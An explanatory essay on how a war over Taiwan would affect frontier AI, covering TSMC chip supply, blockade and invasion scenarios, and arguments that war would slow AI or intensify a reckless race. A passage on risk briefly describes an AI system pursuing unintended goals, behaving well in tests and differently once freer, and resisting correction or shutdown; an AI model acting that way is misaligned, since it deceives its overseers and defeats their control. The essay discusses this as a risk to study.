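# How a war over Taiwan would change frontier AI development and AI safety

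## What a Taiwan war could look like and what frontier AI depends on

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people off the coast of China. The Chinese government claims it as its territory and has threatened to take it by force. Taiwan is also where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors used for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A few companies, known as labs, build these models, and the leading ones are American and Chinese. A war over Taiwan could therefore set the two leading AI countries against each other. It would also threaten the supply of compute, the computing power that labs use to train models, run experiments and serve users.

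People who study the dangers of AI disagree about how a war over Taiwan would affect those dangers. Some expect a war to reduce them, because a chip shortage would slow labs' progress. Others expect it to increase them, because governments would turn AI into a war effort and disregard caution. Still others think it could go either way, depending on when the war came and how it ended. Much of this disagreement is about what governments and labs would choose to do. The physical facts are more certain, and the most certain is that American AI depends on Taiwan.

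### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

Analysts usually distinguish three levels of force that China could use against Taiwan. The lowest is a quarantine. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), defines this as a law-enforcement operation to control sea or air traffic in a particular area. The coast guard leads and the navy stays in the background. In CSIS's limited scenario, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives 48 hours' notice, after which every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must file a declaration with the Chinese authorities. More than ten Chinese patrol ships take up position off Kaohsiung, the port that handled an estimated 57 percent of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. In a week they stop and search one or two vessels. Food and medicine could keep flowing,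 and CSIS would count the operation a considerable success for China if about 75 percent of shipping companies complied, since the purpose is to show who controls the traffic.

The United States might well not fight over a quarantine. When CSIS surveyed experts, only 13 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that it would intervene militarily. Those figures leave out anyone who thought intervention merely probable, but CSIS also found most respondents sceptical. Responding would be difficult partly because Taiwan and its partners would need warships to stop a coast guard vessel from intercepting a freighter, and would then seem to have started the fighting, as a writer in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, pointed out.

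The effect of a quarantine on chip exports has to be inferred, because both CSIS scenarios concern shipping, while AI chips are light, expensive and normally travel by air. Exports could continue almost unaffected unless China also inspected aircraft, which the CSIS definition allows for. The damage would probably come more slowly. CSIS expects the announcement of new rules alone to make businesses less willing to invest or operate in Taiwan, and the chip factories run on electricity from fuel that arrives by tanker.

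A blockade is a military operation to cut the island off. Lin, Hart and colleagues describe three forms in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. In the most violent, which they consider the most plausible, Chinese forces use missile strikes to help win control of the air, the sea and the flow of information. After a week they pause to offer negotiations, and they stand ready to keep the blockade up for months. In a milder form, submarines secretly mine the entrances to the main ports and China closes a zone around the island to ships and aircraft, without firing at Taiwan itself. The mildest form is the same but without the mines.

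For chips, a blockade differs from a quarantine mainly because it closes the airspace, so finished processors could no longer be flown out. The factories would also run short of power. Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy, and Lin and colleagues cite reports that it holds less than two months' supply of coal and natural gas for electricity. For CSIS's *Lights Out?*, researchers played 26 war games of a blockade, each simulating 20 weeks. They concluded that electricity could fall low enough to stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

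The designers varied America's role in the blockade from game to game. At CSIS's *Report Launch* for the study, they described settings ranging from a Taiwan that stands alone, through American escorts for convoys, to a wider war in which China attacks US ships and Japan. The games therefore don't estimate how likely American involvement is. CSIS concluded from the games that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, has said that Taiwan would consider a blockade an act of war.

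CSIS ran 24 war games of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan for *The First Battle of the Next War*. In most of them, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but American and allied forces lost hundreds of aircraft, dozens of ships and tens of thousands of troops. China also lost heavily, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

Experts are more confident that the United States would intervene against a blockade or an invasion than against a quarantine, but intervention is not guaranteed, and no treaty obliges the country to defend Taiwan. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. Japan might also intervene. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, a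 designation that would allow the country's forces to act under its security law, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* (The Straits Times).

An invasion would almost certainly halt chip exports, and the factories might not survive it. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, reports that the United States has considered plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and that a US Army journal has advocated bombing the plants to keep them out of Chinese hands. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, can also disable those machines remotely, according to press reports from May 2024. A factory that has only lost its power and flights can restart once they return, but one that has been bombed or disabled may stay shut for years. The level of force would therefore affect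 how long a shortage lasts as well as how severe it is.

### How likely each is held to be

In their Annual Threat Assessment of 18 March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (ARY News, *China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They added that Chinese officials recognise an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon had sounded more alarmed a few months earlier, when it believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (GDN Online). The two judgements are compatible, because China's leaders could want forces able to win by 2027 without planning to invade that year.

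In spring 2026, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 20 percent, according to The Straits Times. This is a rough estimate from people who mostly have no access to intelligence reports, and it changes with the news.

The assessment's sentence about 2027 and the Polymarket price don't cover lower levels of force, which specialists consider more likely. CSIS judged a quarantine more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. The American and Taiwanese experts it surveyed in 2023 thought a violent blockade slightly more likely than an invasion within five years. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an independent body that advises Congress, reported that the next 24 months could shape cross-strait relations for a long time and that the risk of a quarantine or blockade might rise.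 United Daily News summarised the Commission's findings in *US report warns that cross-strait relations are entering a critical 24 months*.

In the same month, analysts at two American research institutes thought they had spotted a large unannounced Chinese exercise that simulated isolating Taiwan, with ships from three regional commands (UA.News, *Analysts suggest Chinese drills to isolate Taiwan*). An exercise is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show when China might act. The ranking of scenarios, from a quarantine as the most likely to an invasion as the least, has better support than any percentage put on them.

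### How an AI chip reaches an American data centre

Nvidia's GB300, an AI processor, is a useful example because part of its production has moved to the United States. The first step is design, in which Taiwan has little part. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. Its competitor AMD does the same, as does the AI lab OpenAI, which designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the American firm Broadcom.

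A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Taiwan's share is highest at this stage. The Straits Times reports that the island controls more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, and Kumar gives the same share for TSMC alone. The figure includes phone processors, but there is little reason to think AI chips are less concentrated. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but neither can yet replace TSMC at the scale that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom need. OpenAI also went to TSMC for its Jalapeño chip, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

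The processor needs very fast memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, mainly in South Korea. The American company Micron, which has large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan, supplies most of the rest. Taiwan produces only a small share, so a war that stayed around the island would leave most memory production intact.

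Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, brings the supply chain back to Taiwan. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines place the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of microscopic wiring, then fix the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board. The short, dense wiring lets the processor fetch data fast enough to keep working. TSMC does this work only in Taiwan so far. Its planned packaging plant in Arizona will be its first overseas, according to *TSMC reveals that its Arizona advanced packaging plant will open in 2029* (United Daily News). Other companies package chips elsewhere, but TSMC packages most of Nvidia's.

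The last step in making the hardware is assembling the server, the machine that holds the finished chips. Taiwanese firms assemble most of the world's AI servers, but not always in Taiwan. Foxconn, which The Telegraph India described in June 2026 as Nvidia's largest server maker, has built a base for GB300 servers in Houston, and Wistron, also Taiwanese, has set up an assembly line in Dallas. Of the steps that Taiwanese firms carry out, assembly would be the easiest to continue elsewhere during a war, as long as processors and parts kept arriving. Many of those parts come from Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 supply-chain partners there for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform. The assembled servers go to data centres, where they either train new models or do inference, which means running finished models to answer requests and carry out tasks.

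### What the Arizona plants change

TSMC's first factory near Phoenix began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). It makes four- and five-nanometre chips, according to Jacobs's *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*. These numbers are labels for generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer. In July 2026 the plant produced some of the first GB300 processors, which still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026). In Taiwan, TSMC had already started mass production at two nanometres in late 2025, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027*.

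The second Arizona factory should begin mass production in the second half of 2027. The third should start receiving equipment in September 2027, according to the schedule in Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. WPXI reported in *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom* that TSMC was beginning a fifth phase of construction in December 2026. Accounts differ on when the most advanced processes will reach Arizona. Saleem gives 2028 for two nanometres, while Jacobs gives around 2030.

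For AI, the packaging dates matter more. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC aims to have its own packaging there by 2029. TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor in the state. Judging by these schedules, if Taiwan were cut off before those plants were running, the Arizona factory would be making wafers that the United States could not turn into AI chips in large numbers, though an emergency programme might find some capacity sooner.

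Projects under way should raise US chipmaking capacity by roughly half by 2030, but the US would still account for only about 10 percent of global output, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company planned to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, up from roughly $10 billion to $15 billion five years earlier.

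A halt in Taiwanese chip production would hurt Chinese labs too, though less directly than American ones. Huawei designs its own AI chip, the Ascend, which mainland factories now make. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop domestic companies from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. But Chinese developers also want Nvidia's chips, which pass through Taiwan. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Huang about how smugglers had got those chips into China.

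### The leading labs and the gap between them

The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta and xAI also train very large models. The best known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The American labs are ahead. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that their lead is generally believed to be months rather than years, but that its true size is hard to assess. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had already unsettled Washington and Wall Street by then.

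One reason for the uncertainty is that labs do not release everything they have, so comparing public models can miss either side's best work. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American critics accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models. If they are right, a small gap in test scores may overstate how fast Chinese labs could advance without those models to learn from.

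The American lead in AI is a matter of months, while a chip factory takes years to build. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and reached mass production there in late 2024, in peacetime and with its Taiwanese plants at full strength. The labs would keep the chips they already had, so losing Taiwan would not erase the American lead overnight, but it could decide who led a few years later.

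### What "risk from advanced AI" means

The dangers people have in mind when they argue about a Taiwan war fall into two kinds. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. This could happen because developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have no dependable way to inspect the result and tell what it will try to do in a new situation. A model might behave well in every test and differently once it had more freedom to act. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue what people intend, while capabilities research makes them able to do more, and the fear is that capabilities will advance faster than alignment. Estimates of the possible harm range from damaging accidents to human extinction, though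 some researchers think the extreme cases are far-fetched. If control did fail badly, it would matter little which country had built the system.

The second kind is misuse or destabilization by states, which can happen even when the AI works exactly as its operators wish. A government could use AI to break into an enemy's power grid, help design weapons or suppress opposition at home. AI could also be destabilizing without being used in an attack. A state might strike first to stop a rival it believed was about to gain a decisive advantage, and officers who relied on AI for warning and targeting might have too little time to catch a mistake.

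A war could push the two kinds of risk in opposite directions. Slower progress might give alignment researchers more time, while the governments on each side put the models they already had to military use. The two risks also overlap, most plainly when a state chooses to use an unreliable model in its military command systems and the model then fails in a way that nobody in the chain of command may be able to stop in time.

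## The case that a war would lower the risk by slowing AI down

The view that a war over Taiwan would make advanced AI less dangerous depends on the war slowing AI development. Labs make their models more capable partly by training them on more chips each year, and a war would stop most of those chips from arriving. If progress slowed as a result, researchers would have longer to work out how to keep AI systems under control before the systems could do great harm. Governments would have longer to write rules and set up bodies to enforce them, and the public would have longer to understand the technology and decide what it wanted. The risk would fall if people used the extra time well.

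The argument appears mostly in fragments, on AI safety forums. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a commenter in the forum thread *US restricts GPU sales to China* considered what would happen if Beijing responded by invading Taiwan. The commenter assumed that any attempt would destroy TSMC, and expected this to set back the growth of AI models "by years, possibly decades", because chipmaking depends on huge investments, suppliers around the world and unwritten know-how. A more recent forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, makes the milder claim that a conflict "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI by disrupting access to compute". Neither passage includes the further claim that the delay would make the world safer, which comes from the wider fear that capabilities are outrunning alignment research.

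People who value a delay almost never want a war to cause it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that most people who discuss pausing AI want a mutual pause. For example, *alesziegler's quick takes* calls for an immediate international halt if superintelligence is close, and names competition between the United States and China as plausibly the most important pressure against a halt. A war between the two countries would make that pressure far worse. It would also kill a great many people and could turn nuclear, so someone can believe that the delay would reduce the danger from AI and still regard the war as a catastrophe.

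Beijing might be an exception, for reasons that have little to do with safety. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow American labs, as Washington has tried to slow Chinese ones. It is debatable whether they think so now.

### Whether progress depends on new chips

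In early 2025, many people began to doubt that frontier AI needed so many advanced chips, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a reportedly low training cost. *DeepSeek and Taiwan* calls this a misreading. Better methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability, but a lab with better methods and more chips can build more capable models than a lab with the methods alone.

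Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put a number on the dependence. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR: the length of software task, in the time a person would need for it, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a number for how efficiently a lab's methods use that compute. Methods improve through experiments, which need compute of their own (E):

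dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much experimental compute speeds up the improvement of methods, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The researchers derived from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizon.

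They applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In that projection, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. METR has since measured faster growth than the trend they started from, so those dates are already outdated, but the proportion between the two growth rates doesn't depend on those dates. They did not model a war. If compute stopped growing, their equation implies that methods would keep improving, but more slowly each year.

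The evidence for the model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the versions within each family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

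The model excludes by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over the research and improve their own methods without needing more hardware. This exclusion is more important for a war, because labs close to that point when the war began might already have enough chips in their data centres to get past it. The delay argument is therefore strongest for a war that comes well before AI can do most AI research.

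### Whether a war would cut the chips off

The argument applies mainly to a blockade or an invasion, since a quarantine might leave chip exports almost unchanged. It also holds only if the chip shortage affects all AI developers. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* assumes that Taiwan's chip factories are intact when an invasion begins, and asks how quickly Chinese AI could advance if Beijing redirected their output to its own labs. In that case the war would slow American labs and might speed up Chinese ones.

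*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers this unlikely, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers' skill, and China would struggle to win their cooperation after a war. Its greater concern is that, if the factories survived, the United States might agree in a settlement to loosen its export controls or even give China access to TSMC's technology. Chinese labs could then end up with more chips than they would have had in peacetime. The post cites estimates of the shortage's length that run from 20 months to about 15 years, so the delay could be trivial or could extend past most current forecasts of when AI will match human abilities.

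Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, have also bet on the question *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* The market's creator wanted to know which would matter more, the disruption to chip supplies or the boost from military research. In December 2025 the price implied an 18 percent chance that a war would bring advanced AI sooner, so the traders expected the disruption to matter at least as much as the boost.

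This is very weak evidence, partly because only about 15 people had traded. If no war happens, the creator will cancel the market, which gives traders little reason to study the question carefully. If one does happen, the creator plans to look at a Metaculus forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive. A change in that forecast would show that forecasters had changed their minds, but as a commenter on the market pointed out, nobody could observe how AI would have developed without the war. The market also concerns only when advanced AI arrives, and a war could delay it but still make it more dangerous when it came.

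### A forced pause and an agreed one

Most advocates of slowing AI want an agreed pause, in which governments or labs promise to stop training more powerful models for a time. A chip shortage has the advantage of working without trust, because labs can't train on chips they don't have. An agreed pause needs a way to detect cheating, and a commenter under the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that nobody could currently monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce it. The commenter also thought that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible developers. A war over Taiwan would at least affect American and Chinese labs at the same time, though perhaps not equally.

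A shortage would be worse than an agreed pause, though, in how it ends. Governments that agree to a pause can tie its end to a condition, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, and extend the pause if nobody has met the condition. A shortage ends when ships and aircraft can leave Taiwan again, or when new factories open elsewhere. Governments would spend heavily to end it sooner, and it could end however little progress alignment research had made.

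Verifying an agreement is also useful in itself. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that safety advocates may next ask for outside safety audits and for technology that confirms where chips are. Two governments that built such systems for a pause would still have them afterwards, along with some experience of whether the other side kept its word. The commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only to the extent that people used it to set up this kind of governance. After a war, each government would have to guess what the other had trained in the meantime, and would have less reason than before to believe its assurances. A forced pause might therefore delay AI by as many years as an agreed one but leave the two countries less able to manage what came next.

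### The overhang objection

Critics of pausing AI often argue that progress would catch up afterwards. They call the potential that builds up during a pause an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how much more compute labs could put into training if they wanted to and were allowed to. The larger the overhang, the faster capabilities could rise when a pause ended, leaving researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next arrived.

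In a war, the objection is that researchers would keep looking for ways to get more out of each chip while chips were short, and governments would pay for new factories, perhaps more than the world would otherwise have built. When supply returned, labs would combine several years of better methods with a large supply of new hardware. Capabilities would then jump after a lull instead of rising steadily, possibly while the former enemies were still racing each other.

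The objection is stronger against an agreed pause than against a chip shortage. If labs agreed to stop their largest training runs, factories would keep making chips and the unused computing power would pile up. In a shortage, labs would be using every chip they had and could apply better methods as soon as researchers found them, so much of the gain would appear gradually during the war. Methods would probably also improve more slowly, because experiments need chips too. When the shortage ended, new chips would arrive only as fast as factories could make them.

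An example with made-up numbers shows how this limits the jump. Suppose a lab has one million chips and would normally double its stock every year, reaching four million after two years. A war stops all deliveries for those two years. If the old growth rate then resumes, the lab reaches four million chips two years late, and there is no jump. If new factories instead deliver three million chips in the first year of peace, the lab's stock quadruples in a year when it would normally have doubled. Improved methods would add to that acceleration, but the lab still reaches four million chips one year late.

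How far progress would catch up is uncertain. *Cruxes for overhang* places the answer "somewhere in the middle", between resuming at the old rate and returning to where the lab would have been without a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for technologies that had caught up quickly after an interruption, and found few. Land speed records showed a partial, temporary catch-up, and something similar may have happened to the US Navy between the world wars. The same study compares AI chips to engines in vehicles or steel in large structures, inputs whose improvement can advance the whole technology. The comparison is loose, since few of those technologies attracted nearly as much money as AI does now. Still, the record gives no reason to expect that a jump would make up for the whole delay.

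### What people would do with the time

A delay helps only if people use it well. In wartime, ministers and diplomats who might have used it to write AI rules would have more urgent work. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts "little room for safety research" if governments come to see AI as a matter of national survival. The post adds that the two countries might sabotage each other's AI projects badly enough to delay advanced AI significantly, so the same hostility could make the delay longer but less useful.

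A war might also leave a leading lab without enough of a lead to slow down for safety. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation, builds on AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, the leading American lab finds that its AI is working against it, and has time to slow down because it is ahead of its Chinese rival. In the simulation, the American lab starts with about nine times its rival's compute. An invasion then cuts the supply of new chips to American labs to roughly an eighteenth of its previous level, and the rival steals one of the American lab's models. In the version where progress depends only weakly on compute, an invasion in March 2026 shrinks the American lead to three months, which the simulation's author considers too short for a deliberate slowdown, while an invasion in November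 2026 leaves a lead of eight months.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The post says that an invasion would leave both countries with only their domestic chips, but in its code the Chinese lab's compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion. A simulation that slowed both labs would preserve more of the American lead. The underlying worry is still sound. A lab with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, and if a war let its rivals catch up, everyone might have more years but be less willing to use them carefully.

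A further problem is that losing Taiwan's chips would probably cause a deep recession. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which economic warfare bursts America's AI investment bubble while China's industry goes on to lead the world by 2030. A recession would lengthen the delay, since labs buy chips largely with investors' money. But it would also shrink the budget for safety, because much alignment research takes place inside those same labs and much of the rest relies on donors whose wealth is in technology companies. There is a small precedent from November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the team running its charitable fund, which had made AI safety one of its priorities, warned that it would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

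As a rough illustration, suppose a war delayed dangerous AI by two years and the amount of safety work is proportional to its funding. If funding halved for those two years and then recovered, researchers would complete one extra year's worth of safety work, at the prewar rate, before dangerous AI arrived. If funding stayed at half for four years, there would be no extra safety work.

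## The case that a war would raise the risk by turning AI into a war effort

People who expect a war to make AI more dangerous can accept that it would also slow AI down. They worry about how governments would build advanced AI while fighting each other. If leaders came to believe that their country's survival depended on AI, they would take risks they would refuse in peacetime, and the system they eventually built would be more likely to escape control.

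### When AI becomes a question of survival

Scholars of international relations call it securitization when leaders treat an issue as a matter of national survival and set ordinary rules and debate aside. Some of this has happened to AI without a war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and AI companies came to present leadership in AI as a national security need. One of its examples is a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. When officials argue in these terms, choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions about survival, and it gets very hard to defend a rule that might cause delays.

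A war would add to this pressure. Governments at war routinely keep secrets, and outside researchers can't find faults in a model they can't see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even a peacetime race promotes secrecy, takes time and resources away from safety research, and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. An engineer's request for another month of tests, which in peacetime only delays a product, could look like disloyalty in wartime because soldiers might die because of the delay. Government money might replace what investors withdrew in a recession, but a defence ministry would spend it mainly on systems that help to win the war. All of this is inference from how governments behave under threat, because the two leading AI powers have not fought such a war.

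Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are already racing as hard as they can. If they are right, a war could intensify the race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A war would probably end the chip sales at once, and it could persuade Chinese leaders to start racing.

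A war would also make defeat seem closer than any accident with AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the risk of domination by a rival is immediate, while the risk of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals lies in the future. States therefore care more about being ahead than about being safe. In the paper's model, a state that pauses for safety while its opponent keeps going becomes less secure, so both states cut their alignment work to the minimum they can get by with. The argument is about rivalry in general, but it applies more strongly when the rivals are at war.

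The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a war that begins for reasons unrelated to AI, during which American or Chinese leaders realise how important the technology is. It expects less room for safety research, secret projects like the Manhattan Project, assassinations, attacks on chip factories and data centres, and no coordination between the two countries. Leaders would then make their first serious decisions about advanced AI after they had already stopped trusting the other side. The essay describes these ideas as mostly speculation, and they do depend on a guess about how leaders would react.

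*On War* (Ye, 2024), a student paper, uses the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to support a similar guess. Clausewitz reasoned that each side forces the other to match its efforts, which in theory drives both to extremes. He thought real wars stop short of that because they never come as a complete surprise, never consist of a single blow and never have a final result. Ye argues that very advanced AI could remove all three limits, since attacks could be almost instant and the winner's superiority could be permanent. Leaders who believed this would be afraid to hold anything back. Ye adds that fear of an AI catastrophe might restrain them, as fear of nuclear war has so far.

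### How hostility makes developers less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

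A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. They know only that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a number µ. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

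s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. With two teams and µ = 1, both take full precautions as long as e is no higher than 0.5. At e = 0.75 the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and at e = 1 it is 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could get there gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

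In an example with made-up numbers, a team is racing a rival whose system is safe with probability 0.9. The team can be careful, or it can hurry, which improves its chance of winning but makes its own system less safe.

| | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team wins | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance that its system is safe | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected value to the team | 0.36 + 0.54(1 − e) | 0.42 + 0.27(1 − e) |
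| Value if e = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Value if e = 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 31% |

In the careful column, 0.36 is the chance that the team wins safely (0.4 × 0.9), and 0.54 is the chance that the rival does (0.6 × 0.9). Haste becomes the better choice once e exceeds about 0.78. At that point the chance of disaster triples, even though both teams' engineers are as skilled as before.

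The rival might then hurry too. Suppose this returns the chances of winning to 0.4 and 0.6 but lowers the safety of the rival's system to 0.6 as well. The chance of disaster rises to 40 percent, and neither team is more likely to win than it was at the start. If the rival feels the same enmity, it gains from hurrying once e exceeds 0.5, so a team hostile enough to start this race should expect its rival to hurry too.

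A war would plausibly raise enmity, e. Leaders who had thought of a rival's lead in AI as a commercial and diplomatic setback could come to fear that the rival would use it to conquer them. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Someone who took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

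The model gives less support to the claim that secrecy is dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if each knows the other's capability as well as its own, and 33 percent if each knows only its own. A leading team takes fewer safety precautions when it knows a rival is close behind, and secrecy hides how close the rival is. But the model leaves out outside researchers who might find a fault in time, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

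### Whether leaders would fear the enemy more than the AI

The argument assumes that leaders fear a rival's victory about as much as a disaster. They might fear an uncontrolled system much more, since it would threaten them as well as the enemy. In the worked example, a modest difference is enough to keep a team careful. If its leaders rate winning at 100 points and losing to a safe rival system at 0, rushing is no longer worthwhile once they rate a disaster below about −29.

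This depends on how dangerous haste is. If hurrying lowered the safety of the team's system only from 0.9 to 0.8, it would still be worthwhile for the leaders unless they rated a disaster below about −286. Fear of losing control therefore deters reckless shortcuts much better than small ones, and a lab under wartime pressure could take many small ones.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop the objection into a case for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each decide whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, or to pause for maximum safety. The outcome depends heavily on C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence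 requires. Pausing is the better choice once C exceeds about 1.6 if the other state has paused, but only once C exceeds about 8.9 if the other state is racing. Between those values, both states could settle into pausing or into racing, depending on what each expects of the other.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence is mainly expert statements, opinion polls and government measures such as the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. All of it comes from peacetime, and much of it concerns the public or researchers, who would not make the decisions in a war. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The arithmetic is sound regardless, but it doesn't show how high actual leaders think C is.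 Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also argue that racing defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, which are the outcomes such states should most want to avoid. They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too, and not as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, also rejects that description.

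This is encouraging for peacetime diplomacy but much less so for a war, which would destroy the trust both governments need to hold back. Even if both feared losing control of AI more than losing the race, they could still race because neither believed the other would stop.

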